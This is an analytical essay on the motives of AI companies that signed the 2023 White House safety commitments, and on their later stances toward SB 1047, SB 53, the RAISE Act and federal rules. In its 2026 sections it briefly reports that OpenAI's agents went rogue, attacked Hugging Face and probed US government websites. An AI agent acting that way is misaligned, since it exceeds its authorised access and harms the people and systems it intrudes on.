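Microsoft had ties to three of the other six July signatories. It was OpenAI's main investor, had helped lead Inflection's funding round and was Meta's preferred partner for Llama 2. Microsoft stood to benefit whether customers preferred closed models, open ones or a companion chatbot, so it had more to lose than most from a general loss of confidence in AI. These ties also mean that the seven companies did not make fully independent decisions to sign. In its Inflection decision, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated OpenAI's products as part of Microsoft's activities, reasoning that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's policy.

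Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said on signing day that his company was going beyond the White House pledges, partly by supporting licences for highly capable models. He also wanted the industry to adopt the pledges widely and hoped they would contribute to an international code of conduct. Microsoft would not have needed to mention licences that day if it was trying to get by with voluntary promises alone, but it had already asked for them in May and gave up nothing by repeating the request.

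Google opposed an agency to license models, so signing the pledges allowed it to support government involvement without accepting such an agency. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the commitments would support the work of the G7, the OECD and national governments. This matches Google's request in May for consistent rules across countries.

For OpenAI, the pledges mostly described work it was already doing. It was also the company most likely to release a model they covered, since GPT-4 was the leading model and DALL-E 2 was the only image generator the text gave as an example. OpenAI also had reason to want good publicity from the White House, because news of the federal inquiry into ChatGPT had appeared a week earlier. At least one pledge, on watermarking, was not a surprise. FedScoop reported that Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser on cybersecurity, had met executives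 from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies in April and urged them to consider watermarks. This suggests that the watermarking pledge came at least partly from the administration.

Anthropic had made safety its stated purpose and a large part of its appeal to customers and recruits. Signing therefore suited the company whether its executives were worried about safety, commercially minded or both, which makes its motives unusually hard to separate. The best evidence that they were worried is that two months later Anthropic made the promise to pause, which the White House had not asked for.

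### The September signatories

The eight companies that signed on 12 September 2023 were less connected to the dangers the pledges emphasised. Their businesses suggest possible motives for signing, but these are guesses unless something the companies said or did supports them.

Adobe has the clearest link to a particular pledge. It had helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a standard for recording how someone made or edited an image. Adobe sold the software that many people used to make those images, so an industry-wide promise to mark AI-generated pictures would encourage others to adopt a standard Adobe had helped write. Six of the eight signatories that made image or sound models had seats on the coalition's steering committee, according to Wang and colleagues.

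Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, was in a more awkward position because it published its models' weights, and anyone running a copy can switch off the part that adds a watermark. In the July text, companies promised to mark content created by their "publicly available systems", but it is unclear whether that includes pictures someone makes on a home computer with a downloaded model. Stability AI could mark the output of its own website but could not make everyone else do so. Like Meta, it had reason to support rules that did not forbid open release.

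Nvidia made the chips that most of the other companies depended on, and its largest political problem was export controls. In 2022 the United States had barred it from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the administration was reportedly considering further limits. China accounted for up to 25% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, according to Gordon. Signing was an easy way to please the officials who were deciding on those limits. It came eleven days after the publication of Suleyman's plan to use Nvidia's chips to make other companies sign, though there is no evidence that the two were connected. If Nvidia hoped for leniency, it was disappointed, because the administration tightened the controls in October.

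Palantir sold data-analysis software to customers including armed forces and intelligence agencies, so refusing a White House request would have been hard to explain. The pledges about frontier models required little of Palantir because it mainly built software around other developers' models.

Scale AI supplied developers with human-labelled training data and also sold model testing. If other signatories kept their promises on red-teaming, some of them would need to hire a company like Scale. Scale also worked for the US government, so signing could please both its government and developer customers.

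IBM, Salesforce and Cohere all sold AI to other businesses. A bank choosing between suppliers would probably notice if one had made a public safety promise and another had not. The pledges affected Cohere most because its main product was language models it trained itself. IBM had told the Senate that the law should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself, so it was slightly odd for IBM to sign pledges about powerful models. But IBM also sold software to help companies manage the risks of AI, and every new promise in the industry was likely to create some demand for it.

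### Apple

Apple signed on 26 July 2024, about six weeks after unveiling Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers. It had no comparable product to defend in 2023. The timing suggests that Apple treated the pledges as a normal step for a large company entering the market, and its reputation for protecting customers' privacy gave it another reason to look careful.

Apple's later disclosures do not suggest strong interest in the pledges. Among the signatories that made image or sound models, it was the only one for which Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence of marking AI-generated content. Apple had signed late, but marking pictures was one of the easier pledges to keep and advertise.

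### What it cost to stay away

The companies that did not sign included xAI, Mistral, the image-generation company Midjourney, Hugging Face and every Chinese developer. Some may never have been asked, so their absence doesn't show that they refused. The White House described the July group as American companies, which might explain why Mistral, a new French developer, was missing, though foreign companies could join later: the September group included Cohere, from Canada, and Stability AI, from Britain. Chinese developers already had binding rules at home. Gordon reported that chatbots there had to pass a security review and uphold "core socialist values".

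What a company's leaders said about extinction was a poor guide to whether it signed. Meta was among the first to sign, although its executives thought such fears exaggerated. Elon Musk had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, warned that AI might "go Terminator", and said that xAI would help prevent human extinction, but xAI never signed the commitments. The White House had little reason to include it in July 2023, when Musk had only just announced the company and it had no product, but it could have joined later, as Apple did.

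Signing carried no legal advantage, since companies faced no penalty for declining and the reporting duty in Biden's executive order applied to developers whether or not they had signed. Suleyman's proposal to withhold chips from companies that did not sign would have created a severe penalty, because developers need chips to train large models, but the government did not adopt it. Apple waited a year to sign, with no obvious harm to its business.

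A company that stayed away lost some political attention. Biden praised the executives at the signing for their "critical" part in guiding innovation with "responsibility and safety", according to Feinberg's *Biden says AI leaders committing to building ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ tech* (2023). Signatories also remained prominent in later discussions. In August 2026, the Trump administration held private talks on reviewing frontier models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia as participants, all of which had signed in 2023. Their importance to the industry explains the invitations at least as well as their signatures do.

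How much a company stood to lose by not signing probably depended most on who else had signed. Amazon would have stood out because its two largest cloud competitors had signed, and Meta because it had just published a powerful model that others thought too risky to release. Nobody was likely to ask why Scale AI was missing in July, but when it was invited in September, it had little reason to turn down good publicity that required so little of it.

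In the table below, "moderate" means a company's statements or conduct support the proposed motive, and "weak" means the evidence is mainly what the company sold. None of the evidence rules out other motives.

| Company | Business model in 2023 (Apple: 2024) | Likeliest motives | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Social media and advertising; published its models' weights | Keeping open release lawful; forestalling licences; avoiding a conspicuous absence | Moderate |
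| Amazon | Cloud access to its own and others' models | Trust among business customers; matching cloud competitors | Weak |
| Inflection | Companion chatbot | Standing beside larger companies; restraining a race; concern about future AI | Moderate |
| Microsoft | Cloud and business software; investor in other developers | Clear rules; influence over later standards; public confidence in AI | Moderate |
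| Google | Search, advertising and cloud; its own models | Consistent rules across countries without a new agency | Moderate |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and paid access to closed models | Goodwill among officials; credit for existing practice | Moderate |
| Anthropic | Paid access to closed models, sold partly on safety | Concern about future AI; reputation for safety | Moderate for both, but hard to separate |
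| Adobe | Creative software and image generation | Wider use of a provenance standard it helped to found | Moderate |
| Cohere | Language models for businesses | Trust among business customers | Weak |
| IBM | Business software and consulting | Trust among business customers; demand for risk-management tools | Weak |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Goodwill among officials deciding on export controls | Weak |
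| Palantir | Data analysis for governments and businesses | Keeping government customers | Weak |
| Salesforce | Software for managing customer relations | Trust among business customers | Weak |
| Scale AI | Training data and model testing | Demand for testing; government contracts | Weak |
| Stability AI | Openly released image models | Legitimacy for open release | Weak |
| Apple | Phones and computers with built-in AI features | Reputation on entering the market | Weak |

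## Sincere concern or strategic interest

Some of the executives who asked for regulation in 2023 also said that their technology might one day wipe out humanity. Their critics saw this as a sales pitch or an attempt to get favourable rules. Outsiders can only judge an executive's motives indirectly, by checking whether he gave the same warning before he had a product to protect and what his company did once legislators wrote binding bills.

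### Warnings from before the products

Altman expressed his fears about AI before OpenAI was founded. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine could wipe people out without malice, because they were in the way of some other goal.

In the second part of the post, he asked the American government and all others to regulate the development of such machines, which he said would take a new agency. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, companies might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, and a person might have to approve each step by which a program improved itself. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, who later became the head of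 Anthropic.

Defending OpenAI's lead was therefore not Altman's reason for thinking up the agency he proposed to the Senate in 2023. In 2015 he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and he wrote in the same post that technology was often over-regulated. The post is probably the best evidence that his fear was real. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's policy eight years later, because by then he had investors and competitors to think about and could have kept his belief without letting it decide what the company lobbied for.

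The founding aims of the two laboratories are harder to interpret. OpenAI's founders said in December 2015 that they wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and to spread it as broadly and evenly as possible. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected that spreading a dangerous technology widely could be a disaster, and compared doing so to sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb that explodes if anyone builds it slightly wrong. OpenAI's original plan was generous, but not everyone who shared Altman's fears thought it was cautious.

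Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it had become less focused on its original mission of developing AI safely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Giving up good jobs over safety suggests that their concern was sincere, but they left to build the same kind of technology, and their company became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

### The extinction-risk statement

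On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. The organisers checked each one by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

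IT Brew (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, but Yann LeCun of Meta did not. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. Meta and Amazon nevertheless made the White House commitments seven weeks later.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most distinguished scientists in the field, also signed the statement. Both were university professors who were not selling AI products. Their agreement makes it more plausible that a well-informed executive could be frightened, though it doesn't show that any particular executive was.

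The statement required almost nothing of its signatories. It proposes no law and no limit on development, so people who wanted a pause and people who opposed any licensing could both sign it.

### Warnings as advertising

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its report on the statement whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and linked to an earlier article about a "science fiction-infused marketing frenzy" around AI. The suspicion is understandable, because a company that says its future models might end civilisation is also telling investors that those models will be extremely powerful. The warning needn't frighten customers away, since it concerns future models rather than those on sale. It also makes the people who build the technology look like the only ones who know how to control it.

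The critics' best argument is that the laboratories then sped up, whereas an engineer who believed his bridge might kill everyone in the city would stop building it.

The theory that AI companies' warnings were a form of advertising doesn't fully explain them. Companies have safer ways to boast, and regulators can collect public warnings, as OpenAI found when the Federal Trade Commission asked for its statements about risk. The theory also doesn't explain why professors gave the same warning, or why Altman gave it in 2015.

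Laboratories also answer the bridge argument by saying that if someone else is going to build the technology anyway, the world may be safer with careful people in the lead. They may well be right, but someone who only wanted to keep making money could make the same argument, so it doesn't help distinguish sincere concern from commercial interest.

President Trump expressed a related suspicion on 14 September 2026, after several chief executives had called for slower development. In a post quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". His question can support either side, because a company might ask for ruinous rules out of sincere concern or because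 it doesn't expect to get them.

### How little a call for regulation proves

A hypothetical example shows how much an observer can learn from companies' words and from their conduct. Suppose there are 200 AI companies. Half are sincere, meaning they want regulation mainly because they fear the technology, and half are strategic, meaning they want whatever is best for business. An observer who knows nothing else about a company would give it an even chance of being sincere.

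In a hypothetical group of 100 sincere companies and 100 strategic ones, a sincere company might call for regulation with a probability of 0.8, and a strategic one with a probability of 0.7 because doing so wins it goodwill. On average, 80 sincere companies and 70 strategic ones would then call for regulation. About 53% of the companies making the call would be sincere, compared with 50% of the whole group, so an observer would learn almost nothing from the call about whether a company is sincere.

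A legislature then considers a binding bill that would be expensive to obey. Each sincere company has a 0.5 probability of supporting it, since many of them think it is badly written, and each strategic company has a 0.1 probability. That leaves 40 sincere supporters and 7 strategic ones, so the chance that a supporter is sincere rises to 85%.

| What a company does after calling for regulation | Sincere companies (of 80) | Strategic companies (of 70) | Chance that such a company is sincere |
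|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a costly binding bill | 40 | 7 | 85% |
| Does not support the costly bill | 40 | 63 | 39% |
| Supports a costly bill that it expects to fail | 40 | 21 | 66% |
| Supports a bill that costs it little | 72 | 49 | 60% |

A company's support for a bill that would burden it is strong evidence of sincerity, but refusing to support such a bill is only moderate evidence of insincerity, because sincere companies often refuse too. Support is much weaker evidence if the bill is easy to obey or likely to fail, since a strategic company can then gain goodwill without taking on a real burden.

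The calculation assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. But a second warning from the same chief executive adds very little, because whatever led him to give the first would also lead him to repeat it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A single law can attract both sincere and self-interested supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because legal sellers had to close for the day. The Baptists made the public case, and a politician who voted for the laws could please both groups while talking only about morality.

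In 2023, worried scientists could have supported a licensing law on principle, like the Baptists, while a leading laboratory supported it for profit, like the bootleggers, without anyone conspiring or lying. An observer could not infer the laboratory's motives from the scientists' sincerity, or dismiss the scientists' case because the laboratory would profit.

Yandle's theory suggests looking at which parts of a law each supporter cares about. A Baptist who wants liquor shops closed so that people drink less also wants the police to enforce the law, while a bootlegger wants the shops closed but no enforcement. An AI company that praises a safety law but resists its audits and penalties looks more like the bootlegger, though it may have a respectable reason, such as doubts that anyone yet knows how to audit a model.

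The comparison is imperfect because Sunday laws placed no new burden on bootleggers, who were already breaking the law, whereas a law on frontier models would bind the company that asked for it. The same person can also be both sincere and self-interested. Altman may fear the technology and still prefer a law that OpenAI could easily obey.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was a serious test of the companies' support for regulation in 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans, undergo outside audits and protect employees who reported dangers. It would also have tied a developer's liability for a disaster to the quality of its plan, and let the state attorney general sue in some cases before any harm occurred.

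OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that federal agencies should handle dangers such as biological weapons. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

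In the same letter, OpenAI listed the White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way. A year after signing them, it was using voluntary pledges to argue against a binding law, as the theory of forestalling predicts. This doesn't prove that OpenAI signed for that purpose, since a company looking for arguments in 2024 would have cited the commitments whatever its reasons for signing them.

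OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead, and it endorsed three bills in Congress. One would have given legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research resources, and the third would have paid for AI education. As the company described them, none would have required developers to do anything. Its preference for federal law would have been more convincing if it had endorsed a federal bill with duties like those in SB 1047.

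In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, former employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told California's leaders that AI developers had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements in their pledges to the White House and at the Seoul summit. They said the main difference was that the bill would make developers show the public that they were keeping their word. They wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." An OpenAI spokesperson said critics had mischaracterised the company's position, according to B2B News (2024).

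If Saunders and Kokotajlo were right, SB 1047 would have required little new safety work from companies and would mainly have exposed them to liability and enforcement. A company that wanted its pledges to become law should have been able to accept at least some of that exposure.

Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill, though it first asked for changes. The original version would have created a state office to issue detailed guidance and let officials punish companies before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought this was too rigid for such a young science. Legislators dropped the office and narrowed the power to punish companies before harm occurred, but they rejected many of Anthropic's other amendments. Anthropic (2024) then told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It said companies like itself could manage the burden and doubted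 that Congress would act in time.

Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill, and its endorsement was lukewarm. But it did tell the governor in writing that it could accept mandatory audits and greater liability, while Google and Meta sent letters of concern, as ThePrint reported. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody found out how Anthropic would have behaved under it.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

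Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. According to a press release from the California State Senate, the bill would turn the voluntary safety commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. It was therefore an unusually direct test of whether the signatories wanted regulation to replace their pledges, as promised in the White House text.

An analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) names Anthropic as a supporter and no other frontier developer. Two industry groups opposed the bill, and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it. By then legislators had already made many changes to meet objections:

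- they dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030;
- they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- they raised the annual revenue above which the main duties applied from $100 million to $500 million;
- they allowed companies to keep assessments of models for internal use out of public view.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the latest amendments, saying that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. The bill was therefore much like the cheap bill in the invented example, and support for it is only mild evidence of concern. But Anthropic also asked for stricter rules than the bill's. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and regulators to be able to update the requirements. It argued that without a law, competition might lead laboratories to cut back on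 safety and disclosure.

In August 2025, OpenAI wanted a way around California's requirements and asked the governor to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had already signed the European code and committed to letting a federal centre evaluate its models. If California had agreed, the company might have complied with the state's rules without doing anything new.

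A year later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had lobbied against the bill in 2025. Both statements can be true if the support came later, but a company gives up very little by supporting a law that has already passed.

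New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Some safety advocates said these changes watered it down considerably, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that they had succeeded despite millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology firms. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reported at the signing that OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed support. A company that already had to follow California's similar law gave up little by praising New York's.

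### Altman's return to the Senate

Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked for licences, this time about competition with China. He told Senator Ted Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time" and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He also called prior government approval of models "disastrous". *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) noted that Altman had mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023 and that references to it were now notably absent.

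Altman's testimony changed between 2023 and 2025 partly because the senators asked different questions. The 2023 hearing was about oversight, while the 2025 hearing was about winning the AI race. But Altman could still have called for a licensing agency in 2025, and he instead argued against the central feature of his earlier proposal.

Altman had already raised the threat from China in 2023, as a reason to design the proposed agency carefully, but he had still supported creating it. His 2015 post was more dismissive, saying that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome American companies' head start. That head start had shrunk by 2025, so he may have sincerely changed his mind. But OpenAI's models were also far more capable than in 2023, and by the argument he gave the Senate that year, this made a licence more necessary.

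### Money for candidates

By 2026 both sides of the argument over regulation were funding election campaigns. Most of the AI-related election spending came from two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but are legally separate from candidates. Leading the Future got much of its money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It backed candidates who favoured a single national approach to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Public First backed candidates who wanted stricter oversight. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million Public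 First had raised.

The figures below for the midterm elections come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed who won | At least 41 of 48, many in safe seats | 10 of 17 |
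| Spent on Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores lost his primary in June. The two networks' spending on his race is better evidence of what their donors wanted than any statement about "sensible" rules, because he had written one of the few binding laws on frontier models.

Anthropic's donations are fairly good evidence that it wanted stricter law. The money came from the company itself, it was a lot to spend on goodwill, and giving it made Anthropic enemies in the party that held the White House. The donations don't show why Anthropic wanted stricter law, because a company that markets itself on safety might also profit from rules that made its competitors behave more like it.

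OpenAI's position is less clear, because Brockman's money was his own. Both companies have stressed that they are independent of the political groups, the Los Angeles Times reported in June, although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the total political donations of Brockman and his wife Anna at $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. In September 2026 Brockman backed out of giving the network a further $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which credits the New York Times. OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national rules the same month.

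Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through two groups of its own. It had never asked for strict regulation, so the spending didn't contradict any earlier promise.

### OpenAI's calls for binding rules in 2026

OpenAI had begun to change course before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal framework based on the state laws. In August it asked California to expand SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards.

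Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, as saying such rules could create a "moat" by raising costs for newer developers. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so his objection depends on the rules spreading to smaller companies.

The company went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. The regulation would include common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and shared measures of how far AI systems were improving their successors. It would apply to a handful of rich laboratories and exempt start-ups. Reuters' *OpenAI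 pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the appeal to the incidents in which OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue.

In the same post, Lehane endorsed four California bills:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Designate independent organisations to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Set registration and independence rules for AI auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots |
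| AB 1864 | Make suppliers of synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards |

All four bills had already passed the legislature, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that the governor had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI could have influenced at most the governor's decision. AB 1864 mainly binds other companies, and SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate assessors and auditors, so the chatbot bill was the most likely to cost OpenAI money.

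The call for federal law was a bigger step and clearly departed from the voluntary partnership OpenAI had proposed in 2025. But Lehane didn't name a federal bill that OpenAI would support. He wrote that the company would engage with the proposals in Congress and expected to back legislation that raised safety standards. July's FRONTIER Act was already one candidate. According to WLRN, the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. Endorsing that power would have been much stronger evidence of sincere concern than asking for regulation in general.

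Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft of a bill that Anthropic wrote and shared with members of Congress. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside reviews. The government could block a model only if the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block it, and no other agency could suspend the model.

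Anthropic was offering to accept binding duties and a power to stop its products, which is more than any company promised in 2023. It also proposed very strict conditions for using that power and wanted to override some state laws. A company that drafts its own restrictions can choose ones it finds acceptable, so its response to somebody else's bill is a better test of its sincerity.

### The pauses and the White House accord

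OpenAI also held back some of its own work in 2026. In August it paused some internal projects involving Astra, its most capable model, until it had installed stronger security controls. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new version of Astra.

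These actions required sacrifices, unlike most of what the companies promised in 2023. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and a harsher law. A company that cared only about its business would also have had good reason to pause. The pauses would be stronger evidence of concern for the public if they had come before the incidents.

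On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The promise of an auditor goes beyond the 2023 commitments, but the accord has no more legal force than those commitments did.

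OpenAI signed the pledge 20 days after Lehane had written that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. These positions are consistent, since a company can want a law and accept a pledge in the meantime. But the signature doesn't help identify OpenAI's motives, because Meta, which had rejected common safety standards that same month, also signed the pledge.

### Changes of mind

OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, voluntary testing in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2026. A company may honestly change its mind twice in three years, particularly about a fast-changing technology. An honest change should usually follow new evidence about the danger, while a strategic one is more likely to follow a change in what the public or the government will reward.

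The change in 2025 looks mostly political. Models had become more powerful, which by Altman's earlier reasoning strengthened the case for control, but the new administration disliked regulation. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI could cite new evidence. Lehane acknowledged that the company was backing some bills it had not endorsed before, and said this was because of the recent jump in capabilities.

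Public opinion had moved the same way, however. In a Pew survey reported in February, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. By the November election, according to NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters thought that AI would do society more harm than good. A company would therefore have had reason to call for stricter rules that autumn whether it was responding to the evidence or to voters.

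The new Congress may provide a way to tell the two explanations apart. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. OpenAI asked in September for shared ways to measure that kind of progress, so if it was sincere, it would have little reason to oppose these requirements.

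Anthropic has supported legislation more consistently, but it too has retreated, dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Whether OpenAI was sincere may have no single answer, because people within a company disagree. In May 2023, Brockman, Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-wrote an OpenAI essay on how to govern superintelligence. By Altman's second testimony, Sutskever had left, along with about half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of powerful AI, according to Goldman. Nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales at that time. The people who chose OpenAI's policies in 2025 were partly different from those who wrote its warnings in 2023.

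Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company's opposition to SB 1047 was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He was referring to an effort, at OpenAI and across the industry, to evaluate the long-term risks of very powerful AI. If he remembers correctly, some people at the company were planning seriously for those risks before ChatGPT existed and before Congress took any interest, which is hard to explain as a response to political pressure.

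He and Saunders also gave examples of OpenAI falling short of its own standards. They wrote that it had released GPT-4 prematurely in India, in violation of its internal safety procedures, and had made departing staff give up the right to criticise it or risk losing millions of dollars in shares. Both men were hostile to the company, having resigned because they no longer trusted it, but they also risked a good deal of money by speaking out.

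None of these accounts explains why OpenAI signed the White House commitments. An email or memo from the weeks before 21 July 2023, in which executives discussed what they would gain by signing, would be far better evidence than recollections published a year later. Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI is an obvious place to look for one, though it could reveal only one of the sixteen signatories' reasons.
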